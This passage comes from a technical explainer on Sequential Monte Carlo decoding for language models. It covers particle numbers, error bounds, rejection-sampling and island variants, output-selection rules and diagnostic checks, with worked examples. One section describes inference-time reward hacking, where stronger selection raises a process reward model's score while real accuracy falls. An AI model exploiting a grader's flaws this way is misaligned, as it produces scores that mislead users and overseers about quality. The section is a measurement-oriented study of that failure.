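The required number of particles grows so quickly because small inconsistencies can compound. If each of fifty steps inflates the score by 2%, together they inflate it by a factor of 2.7. Golowich and colleagues instead assume that the total error is limited at every depth, so errors don't compound in their formula. Zhu and Lu also prove that, in the worst case, every sampler that can only draw from the base model and query the scores needs time of order (1 + ε)^(2H/3). A polynomial-time guarantee in their setting therefore requires ε to shrink in proportion to 1/H.

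The limit on L excludes a reward of exactly zero, because a drop from any positive score to zero is an infinite factor. The result therefore doesn't cover problems where an answer is simply right or wrong. The other bound does cover them, because C_act limits only increases in the score.

### Why perfect scores are not enough

Even when every score equals V*, SMC needs on the order of √H particles. Golowich and colleagues show this with texts made of two tokens, 0 and 1, which the base model generates with equal probability. In one version of their example, each 1 raises the true value by a third and each 0 lowers it by a third, so 1 has probability 2/3 at every step under the target distribution.

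Take two particles. If one draws 1 and the other draws 0, their weights are 4/3 and 2/3, so 1 gets its correct share of 2/3. If both draw 1, which happens a quarter of the time, normalising makes their weights equal, and the program keeps no trace of the fact that both did well. The same happens if both draw 0. The average share of 1 is therefore

1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 58%

instead of 67%. The population has a fixed number of places, so two good particles can't have more descendants than two bad ones. With eight particles the share is 64.7%, and with 32 it is 66.2%. The shortfall is about 0.15/N at each step, and it adds up over the text.

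The table gives the resulting total variation error, using a normal approximation.

| Steps | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 500 | 35% | 9% | 2% |
| 5,000 | 85% | 27% | 7% |

Multiplying the number of steps H by 100 raises the error about tenfold until it nears its maximum, so N has to grow with √H. Systematic resampling doesn't help, because the shortfall comes from normalising the weights, which happens before any rounding. With 32 particles and a 50-line solution, however, the error is 3%, which is small compared with the damage wrong scores can do. The general bound for that cell of the table is 10.2, more than 300 times the actual error.

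One particle would be enough if the program scored both tokens exactly before choosing, as explained in the first section. If the scores are approximate, they must be nearly perfect. Zhu and Lu bound the error of such a sampler by 2Hε over H steps, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 over 50 steps requires ε to be at most 0.001.

### SMC with rejection sampling

Golowich and colleagues combine the two approaches in SMC with rejection sampling (SMC-RS). To fill the N places at the next step, the program

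1. picks one of the current prefixes at random, all with equal probability,
2. lets the base model extend it by one step,
3. accepts the longer prefix with probability V̂(new) / (η · V̂(old)),
4. repeats until it has accepted N prefixes.

The constant η must be at least the largest possible rise in the score, so that the acceptance probability never exceeds 1. In the two-token example, η = 4/3 works. The program then always accepts a 1 and accepts a 0 half the time, so each place receives a 1 with probability 2/3, whatever the other places hold.

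The error bound becomes

error ≤ (1/√N) · Σ √(χ² divergence at step h)

which is zero for perfect scores, even with one particle. For nearly perfect scores the gain is large. With a divergence of 0.0004 at every step, H = 50 and C_act = 2, a guaranteed error of 0.1 takes 100 particles instead of 500,000. With a divergence of 1, it still takes about 240,000.

Each place needs up to about η attempts on average, and the program must generate and score a new step each time. In the example, this adds a third to the work. A process reward model whose score can jump from 0.01 to 0.9 needs η = 90, which would cancel most of the benefit. Golowich and colleagues prove these results but don't include SMC-RS in their experiments.

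SMC-RS also doesn't preserve lineages. Step 1 picks parents with replacement, so even with perfect scores, lineages merge as quickly as under multinomial resampling. With perfect scores, running the one-particle version 16 times would be a better way to get 16 varied texts.

Another variant runs the particle filter unchanged, then returns its text with probability proportional to Ẑ and otherwise starts again. This corrects for the filter treating runs with low and high estimates equally. If all scores are within a constant factor of the true values and N is large enough (proportional to H, up to a logarithmic factor), the remaining error falls exponentially as particles are added, instead of as 1/√N.

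### A limit for methods that never look ahead

These improvements still leave some dependence on length. Golowich and colleagues call a particle method myopic if its choice of prefixes at step h uses no scores from later steps. It also can't recover a prefix once it has dropped it. Ordinary SMC is myopic under any of the resampling rules discussed earlier, and so is SMC-RS. They prove that for very long texts, no myopic method with at most

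log H / (4 log log H)

particles is reliable in the worst case, even if C_act is 2 and all scores are within a factor of about 20 of the true values. For any such method, there is a case in which some set of texts holds at least half of the target's probability but makes up a vanishing share of the output. The method may even inspect the scores of every possible prefix up to step h, so extra computation on the current step doesn't help.

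The construction starts with one particle and a target distribution whose text matches each token of a hidden string of 0s and 1s with probability 60%. The score accounts for each token one step late. Because it leaves out only the newest token, it stays close to the true value. But each of the particle's tokens is sampled before the score shows which choice is better, so only about half of them match. Over 1,000 tokens, text from the target has about 600 matches and the particle's text has about 500, so the two distributions barely overlap.

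Two particles can solve this puzzle if one holds a 0 and the other holds a 1 until the late score arrives. To make a puzzle that two particles can't reliably solve, the construction delays the score for one token until the end of a long block and places a copy of the one-particle puzzle inside the block. If the particles choose different values for the first token, each value has only one particle for the inner puzzle, and that particle fails. If they choose the same value, the program has guessed the first token blindly. Repeating the block many times makes it unlikely that every guess is right. The construction for three particles puts the two-particle puzzle inside a longer block, and the same step extends it to larger numbers of particles.

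The lower bound grows extremely slowly with text length and is only 1.3 particles for a text of a million steps. It therefore does not restrict someone running 32 particles in practice, but it does show that no fixed number works at every length. A mathematical solution could have a similar structure if its first choice could be tested only at the end and it needed several open choices in between. The theorem does not cover backtracking, which lets later scores affect earlier choices. The gap between this slow growth and the H² in the upper bound has not been closed.

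### Experiments with coverage and particle number

To test the effect of action-level coverage alone, Golowich and colleagues returned to Qwen3-0.6B and its short stories. The base model wrote a plain story, and each of the 50 target distributions came from the same model prompted for a particular style. The reward was the ratio of the two probabilities, which let them compute V* exactly. They ran 32 particles for 32 tokens. Because the worst-case factor C_act can't be computed in this setting, they used the average KL divergence per token between target and base model instead. Sampling error rose clearly with this divergence, and four other sets of prompts gave similar results.

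Good scores don't compensate for a base model that rarely generates what the target requires. A better prompt, or a proposal closer to the target, may help more than extra particles.

They then varied N from 2 to 128 with imperfect scores and plotted error against running time for SMC, best-of-N and sequential importance sampling, which uses the scores to choose each next token but doesn't let texts replace one another. SMC had the lowest error throughout, and its error fell as N grew. The comparison disadvantages best-of-N because error was measured as distance from the target. With 128 texts, best-of-N returns one from roughly the top 1% by reward, while the target only favours texts in proportion to their reward.

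Golowich and colleagues compared SMC with best-of-N on each MATH500 problem, using N = 32 and 100 runs per problem. Both methods returned the text that the process reward model scored highest. SMC was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems, and the AIME results were similar. With 100 runs, each accuracy has a standard error of up to 5 points, so small differences on single problems could be noise, but the overall pattern is convincing. The χ² divergences in their story experiments were far larger than N, so SMC can work well with scores that are much too inaccurate for the guarantee to apply.

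Resampling can greatly reduce the number of particles needed when the intermediate checks are informative. Loula and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B with 5, 10 and 50 particles on four tasks with strict rules for the output. In data science, molecule design and database queries, SMC with 5 particles was more accurate than importance sampling with 50 particles and no resampling. In the fourth task, inferring goals, SMC needed 10 particles to outperform it. These tasks suit SMC because a program can detect many errors long before the text is complete.

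Small populations also helped the diffusion models in *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Two particles were clearly better than one, and three or four usually gave the best results. Four was the largest number tested on the two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### Setting N from the number of resampling events

Since the error bounds are too loose, the merging of lineages gives a better starting point. By the earlier estimate of 2N/(e + 2) surviving lineages after e events, keeping k lineages takes about

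N = k(e + 2)/2

particles. Four lineages need 16 particles for six events and 64 for 30. Uneven weights raise the number, while a resampling rule that preserves more prefixes lowers it. If the result exceeds the budget, it is usually cheaper to resample less often than to add particles.

A pilot on about 100 problems of the intended kind can then test the choice, using 8, 16, 32 and 64 particles and recording accuracy, oracle coverage and the number of generated tokens for each. The run of 64 should also be compared with two separate runs of 32. If the two smaller runs together cover more problems, the larger run has wasted particles on copies.

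### One large population or several small ones

Splitting 32 particles into four groups of eight, called islands, that never exchange copies guarantees at least four lineages at the end. A single population of 32 has no such guarantee and, with equal weights, would shrink to one lineage after about 62 resampling events.

Islands also limit the damage from one overrated opening. Suppose 5% of openings are traps that score high enough to take over any group containing them but never lead to a correct answer. A single population of 32 particles contains at least one trap in 81% of runs. If those particles are split into four islands of eight, all four islands contain a trap in only 1.3% of runs.

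When the scores are good, this separation is wasteful. Suppose only 5% of openings are promising, and the scores identify them. If just one of the 32 particles has such an opening, resampling can copy it into nearly all 32 places in a single population, but into only eight with islands. If each copy succeeds independently 30% of the time, the chance of at least one correct text is nearly 100% with a single population and 94% with islands.

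Small islands also have a larger bias. *On parallel implementation of Sequential Monte Carlo methods* (2013) shows that the bias of independent islands depends only on the size of each island, so averaging over more islands doesn't reduce it. In the two-token example with 500 steps, four islands of eight particles have an error of 35%, the same as one island of eight, while a single population of 32 has an error of 9%.

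Part of the remedy is to weight each island by its estimate Ẑ. In the example with two particles, Ẑ after one step is 4/3 if both drew 1, 1 if they differed and 2/3 if both drew 0. The weighted average share of 1 over many islands is then

1/4 × 4/3 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 × 0 = 2/3

which is correct. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ReSight-SMC*, pool islands this way for models that answer questions about images. A particle's final weight is its share within its island multiplied by the island's share of the total Ẑ. An island that a trap has taken over ends with Ẑ = 0 if the final reward is exact, so its texts get no weight.

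Over a long text the estimates diverge, and one island can end up with nearly all the weight. *On parallel implementation of Sequential Monte Carlo methods* therefore also studies copying and deleting whole islands when the effective sample size across islands falls too low. This typically helps when islands are small and numerous, and in the paper's large-population analysis it always has a lower mean squared error than independent islands. But it deletes entire lineages again, which defeats the purpose of using islands to preserve different openings during decoding.

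Zhang and colleagues report better overall results than Power-SMC with four models on five benchmarks. Their decoder also directs some particles to particular parts of the image and combines the weights of texts that share an answer, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of islands alone.

A single population is the better default if the early scores rank prefixes well in the test described earlier. If they don't, and there is a reliable check for finished texts, four islands of 8 or 16 particles each are a reasonable choice. Islands with far fewer than eight particles lose most of the benefit of resampling, and islands with one particle each are equivalent to independent sampling.

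## Choose the output and check the run

Most users want only one of the N texts that a decoder finishes, and the rule for picking it can undo the benefits of careful decoding. It can discard the unusual solutions that gentle resampling kept, or give a grader's score much more influence than the weights did. In one experiment by Ahmadi and colleagues, accuracy on GSM8K problems was 71% or 87% with the same finished texts, depending only on this rule.

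### Three output rules

A weight draw picks one particle with probability equal to its normalised final weight. Of the three rules, only this one is meant to produce a sample from the target. Each run gives one independent sample, because further draws from the same population share ancestors with the first.

Taking the highest-scoring particle adds a round of best-of-N at the end. If 10% of the target's texts score above some level, drawing a particle by weight returns one of them 10% of the time, while the best of 32 independent texts exceeds that level 97% of the time. Golowich and colleagues describe choosing the highest scorer as typical for mathematics, where any correct answer is acceptable. The program has to compare scores because weights can rank the particles differently. Under the ratio rule, a text whose score has risen from 0.2 to 0.6 since the last resampling event has weight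 3, while one that has stayed at 0.9 has weight 1.

A vote groups the texts by final answer and returns the most common answer. It is used to find a correct answer rather than to sample from the target distribution, and Ahmadi and colleagues say that their voted answer is not a sample from the power distribution. Differently worded versions of the same answer count together. The program must therefore be able to tell when two answers agree, so voting is better suited to numbers and multiple choice than to stories.

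Suppose a run ends with these eight particles:

| Text | Copies | Weight of each copy | PRM score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 0.125 | 0.80 | 15 |
| C | 1 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 20 |
| D | 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 20 |
| E | 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 20 |

The weight draw returns 15 in 50% of draws, 20 in 35% and 12 in 15%. The second rule returns 12, because A has the highest score. A vote among all eight particles returns 15, which gets four votes, while 20 gets three and 12 gets one. If the program merges exact copies before the vote, 20 wins with three votes, and 15 and 12 get one each.

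Separate attempts seldom make the same mistake, so their agreement is evidence that an answer is right. But resampling made the four copies of B from a single attempt, so any mistake in it gets four votes. Merging exact copies leaves B with one vote, but C, D and E may share everything except their last sentence and would still have three. A stricter count uses the founder labels described earlier to give each lineage only one vote for each answer.

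### Voting against drawing by weight

In their power-sampling experiments, Ahmadi and colleagues tested each combination of two resamplers and two output rules on three models and five benchmarks. For the vote, they merge token-identical texts, group equivalent answers without using the reference answer, and break ties by total weight. For code, they group programs that behave identically on test inputs written by the model.

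Voting beat the weight draw in 24 of the 30 comparisons, tied in four and lost in two. Both losses were with Qwen3-4B, one on HumanEval with systematic resampling and the other on AIME with Chopthin, each by one problem. The table gives the average accuracy over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

| | Weight draw | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic resampling | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Chopthin | 56.3% | 58.1% |

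Changing the output rule added about 1.7 points on average, compared with about 0.7 for changing the resampler. It also requires no further text from the model, except the test inputs for code.

The largest combined gain was on GPQA with Qwen3-4B, where accuracy rose from 29.8% to 40.4%. However, a single text from ordinary decoding scored 39.9%, so most of this gain only recovers accuracy that power sampling had lost. On AIME, the same model scored 18.9% with ordinary decoding and 15.6% with Chopthin and voting. The main comparison also omits a vote among 32 independent texts, which would show how much of the gain requires SMC.

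Even after voting, accuracy stayed below oracle coverage in every setting, by a median of 4.2 points. This gap overstates how much a better selection rule could recover on multiple-choice tests. If the particles' answers spread at random over two of four options, they include the correct option half the time, but nothing in the population shows which of the two is correct.

### One population, four selectors

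In their diffusion-model experiments, Ahmadi and colleagues saved every final population and applied four rules for choosing the output to each one. The choice of rule mattered considerably for Dream-7B on GSM8K when the model's own confidence guided the search.

| | Highest confidence | Vote, all particles | Vote, distinct texts | Highest PRM score | Oracle coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial resampling | 77.6% | 77.7% | 78.1% | 78.2% | 78.5% |
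| LP-SMC | 70.6% | 72.9% | 81.3% | 86.7% | 89.9% |

With multinomial resampling, the rule for choosing the output hardly matters because the population usually contains only one distinct text. LP-SMC keeps more texts, and the four rules differ by up to 16 points. Someone who tested only the first two rules would conclude that preserving lineages is harmful.

When the output was selected by confidence, multinomial resampling was more accurate than LP-SMC in nine of the twelve combinations of model, benchmark and guidance. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that this rule undervalues the low-confidence lineages that LP-SMC is designed to keep. That explains why the rule misses the additional correct texts, but not why accuracy falls. Accuracy probably falls because a more varied population also contains more wrong texts in which the model is confident, and the rule selects the most confident text.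 When a mathematics PRM guided generation on HumanEval, LP-SMC raised coverage, but accuracy under confidence selection fell from 50.0% to 42.7%.

Merging copies raised accuracy from 72.9% to 81.3% in the table, and it helped in 11 of the 16 populations guided by the model's confidence. But when a PRM guided the search, merging lowered accuracy in all eight populations, by 0.1 to 2.4 points. The number of copies partly reflects how highly the guide scored a prefix, so merging probably discards useful information when the guide is good. Merging is therefore a sensible default when the quality of the weights is doubtful, and an option to test when the scores have proved reliable.

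Choosing the output with the same PRM that guided the search beat the vote among all particles in four of those eight populations and lost in the other four. The largest loss was on MATH-500 with Dream-7B and LP-SMC, where the PRM's choice was correct on 48.2% of problems and the vote on 55.0%. Over-optimisation may not be the cause, because 40.4% of Dream-7B's texts on that benchmark contain no final answer in the required form. The vote excludes such texts, but the PRM can still select one. Removing them before applying any rule would make the comparison fairer.

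The results of voting also depend on how agreement is defined. In these experiments, two programs counted as the same answer only if their code was identical after standard formatting. Under this rule, voting gained little on HumanEval with LLaDA-1.5 and LP-SMC, reaching 41.5%, while selecting with a reward model for finished programs reached 56.1%.

### When a higher score means a worse text

Over-optimisation means the grader's score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure stops improving or falls. Suppose 20% of a model's texts are correct and score 0.9, and 79% are wrong and score 0.3. The remaining 1% are also wrong but contain something that makes the grader score them 1.0. The table shows what best-of-N returns.

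| N | Average score of the returned text | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 20% |
| 8 | 0.82 | 77% |
| 16 | 0.90 | 83% |
| 32 | 0.93 | 72% |
| 128 | 0.97 | 28% |

The score rises throughout, but accuracy peaks at around 16 texts. A draw from the tilted distribution returns a correct text 42% of the time and one of the overrated texts 2.3% of the time, regardless of the number of particles. Drawing by weight therefore gives up much of the possible gain but puts a fixed limit on the harm from overrated texts. If wrong answers are scattered, a vote also avoids most of this harm, because overrated texts get no extra votes for their scores.

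*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that such a rise and fall in the true reward is inevitable for a broad class of inference-time methods, including best-of-N. It proposes tuning the selection strength to stop before the decline.

Detecting the decline requires a second reward that the search did not use. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the usual measurement for best-of-N and for a form of reinforcement learning, which is to plot the scores from the optimised reward model and a held-out one against the distance from the original model. The gap between the two scores indicates the degree of over-optimisation.

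A brief literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measured a guiding reward rising while a held-out reward fell under SMC or step-level search. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) has part of the design needed for such a measurement. It steers a diffusion model towards text that a classifier rates as toxic and also reports perplexity, a measure of fluency that its toxicity search doesn't optimise. Perplexity could reveal garbled text, but it can't show whether fluent text that the classifier rates as toxic is actually toxic.

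To run the test on a decoder, one can take problems with known answers and vary the number of particles, say 1, 4, 16 and 64, recording the PRM score and the correctness of each returned text. If both rise, the grader is still useful at that strength. If the score rises and accuracy falls, there are two things to try separately:

- Replace the highest-score rule with a weight draw or a vote on the same saved populations. If accuracy recovers, the last selection caused the loss.
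- Run the search again with a smaller power of the score. If that helps even with the output rule unchanged, the tilt during generation was too strong for the grader.

The second reward has to be independent in practice, and two PRMs trained on the same labels may share the same mistakes. Ahmadi and colleagues also chose not to use the tests visible in the prompt to select programs, because MBPP uses those tests for grading and HumanEval repeats many of them in its hidden tests.

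### Wrong target or lost population

A high average score doesn't by itself show that a run has overshot, because a tilt is meant to raise the score. The base model's own texts can show by how much. For any property f of a text, its average under the tilted distribution is

average of f = Σ r(x) f(x) / Σ r(x)

where both sums run over independent texts from the base model. With f = r, this predicts the average reward. Suppose half of the base model's texts have reward 0.2 and half 0.8, for an average of 0.5. The intended tilt raises the average to (0.2² + 0.8²)/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.68. If the decoder's weight draws average 0.79, it is sampling something sharper than the user asked for. (The prediction is reliable only if the weights r have a reasonable effective sample size, so a very strong tilt needs many base texts.)

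When the reward is exactly 0 or 1, the average reward under the target is always 1, so the check needs a different property. In the factoring example, one could use the share of correct solutions that begin with factoring, which is 40%. One can measure this share among the correct texts from independent sampling, then compare it with the share across many runs of the decoder.

| Share of weight on factoring | Average over runs | Single runs | Diagnosis |
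|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy run | about 40% | mostly near 40% | – |
| Wrong target | 2% | mostly near 2% | the weights favour substitution too strongly |
| Lost population | about 40% | 0% or 100% | the target is right, but each run keeps one opening |

You can't tell the last two rows apart from a single run, because a run that ends with no factoring solutions is consistent with both. Real decoders can also have both faults, and a small population has some bias even with the right weights.

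Repeated runs can also help detect premature commitment on problems without known answers. If populations represented the target well, two particles from the same run would agree on the answer about as often as two from different runs. If, instead, all eight particles answer 12 in five runs and 15 in five others, particles from the same run agree 100% of the time, while those from different runs agree only 44% of the time. This gap arises because each run committed to a single answer that was determined by chance. But if every run commits to the same wrong answer, the two rates are equal and the test doesn't detect the problem.

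### Bounds on the normalising constant

Zhao and colleagues offer a more formal check. The estimate Ẑ from the previous section averages to Z over many runs, but its logarithm averages to less than log Z. For example, if Ẑ is 0.1 in half the runs and 0.3 in the others, its average is 0.2, but the average of log Ẑ is −1.75, below log 0.2 = −1.61. The average of log Ẑ over ordinary runs is therefore a lower bound on log Z.

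The upper bound requires an exact sample from the target. The program protects that text from deletion, as particle Gibbs does with its reference. Over many such runs, log Ẑ averages to at least log Z:

average log Ẑ, ordinary runs ≤ log Z ≤ average log Ẑ, runs with an exact sample

The difference between the bounds limits how far the distribution of a text drawn by weight can be from the target distribution. The difference is at least the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions between the two distributions. This limit does not apply to the highest-scoring text or the voted answer.

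In the earlier example with two tokens and exact scores, 32 particles and 50 steps put the bounds about 0.09 below and above log Z. The gap of 0.17 between them guarantees a total variation error of at most 21%. The actual error is about 3%, so this guarantee is loose, but the general error bound from the previous section was 10.2, which is too large to guarantee anything.

Zhao and colleagues used these bounds on their toxic-story task. When the base model wrote the stories without resampling, generally none qualified, so every weight was zero and the lower bound was useless. Resampling with learned twists eventually brought the two bounds together. Using the twists to steer each token did so with orders of magnitude fewer particles, with or without resampling.

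Golowich and colleagues caution that such estimates are guaranteed to be tight only if SMC is accurate. An inaccurate sampler can still look reliable. Suppose the base model begins with A or B equally often and every text earns a reward of 1, so log Z is 0. The intermediate score is 1 for A but one millionth for B. With 32 particles, nearly every run deletes all the B texts and estimates Z at about 0.5. The average of log Ẑ is −0.71, and repeated runs agree closely because they all miss the same half of the target.

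An exact sample can reveal the loss. If it begins with B, the program has to keep it, and its last weight of a million raises log Ẑ to about 9.6. If it begins with A, log Ẑ is only −0.68. The average of the two is about 4.5, far enough above −0.71 to make the problem clear. But a single exact sample begins with A half the time, which gives "bounds" of −0.71 and −0.68. The close agreement looks reassuring, even though the true value, 0, lies outside them. Using five independent exact samples reduces the chance of missing B to 3%.

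For a mathematics problem, any correct solution that the base model writes without help, using ordinary decoding, is an exact sample. The check is therefore practical on problems that the model sometimes solves, and least practical on the hardest ones, where the decoder is most likely to go wrong.

### Compare with best-of-N problem by problem

A decoder can raise the average success rate on a benchmark while doing worse on many of the problems. For example, if it raises the success rate from 50% to 70% on 60% of the problems and lowers it from 50% to 40% on the rest, the average rises by 8 percentage points. Collapse could cause such losses because it leaves fewer different texts to choose from in the final selection.

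Golowich and colleagues designed the per-problem comparison from the previous section to check whether SMC's advantage comes from a few large gains that outweigh widespread losses. SMC did at least as well as best-of-N on the vast majority of MATH500 problems, so losses were not widespread. The same PRM chose the final text for both methods, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of resampling during generation. It doesn't test whether another output rule would have worked better for either method.

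SMC should do worse on some problems by chance. With 100 runs of each method per problem, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of up to 7 points. If both methods succeeded half of the time on all 500 problems, SMC would still score at least 14 points lower on about 14 of them. A second set of runs on the problems where SMC did worst would show which losses are real.

With N = 32, the full experiment takes 3.2 million texts. A pilot with 50 problems and 20 runs of each method takes 64,000, but its standard error for one problem is up to 16 points, so it can detect only severe harm. The pilot should include some easy problems, because a decoder can do more harm where ordinary sampling already works.

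### Symptoms, causes and tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The ESS is high after every event, but few openings remain | Equal-weight resampling, possibly too frequent | Log the ESS before each event and count founder labels |
| Most lineages disappear in the first few steps | Early scores exaggerate differences between prefixes | Finish prefixes many times and compare success rates with scores at each depth |
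| One prefix keeps gaining copies although the scores don't change | The program never divides out earlier scores | Append a line that adds nothing to every prefix; the new weights should be nearly equal |
| Weight draws score higher than reweighted base texts | The target is too sharp | Derive the target from the weight formula, then repeat with a smaller power of the score |
| Particles in one run agree, but separate runs disagree | Each run commits early by chance | Compare agreement within runs and between runs |
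| Repeated runs agree on Ẑ, but runs with an exact sample give much higher values | All runs miss the same part of the target | Use several exact samples and see which openings ordinary runs lack |
| Coverage is high, but the returned answer is often wrong | The output rule misses correct texts | Apply several rules to the same saved populations |
| The PRM score rises with N while accuracy falls | Over-optimisation of the PRM | Try a weight draw or a vote first, then a weaker tilt |
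| Finished texts fill the population while others are still growing | The weights of unfinished texts keep shrinking | Resample unfinished texts separately and compare the results |
| Texts become incoherent just after resampling | The program copied the text without its cached state | Recompute next-token probabilities without the cache |
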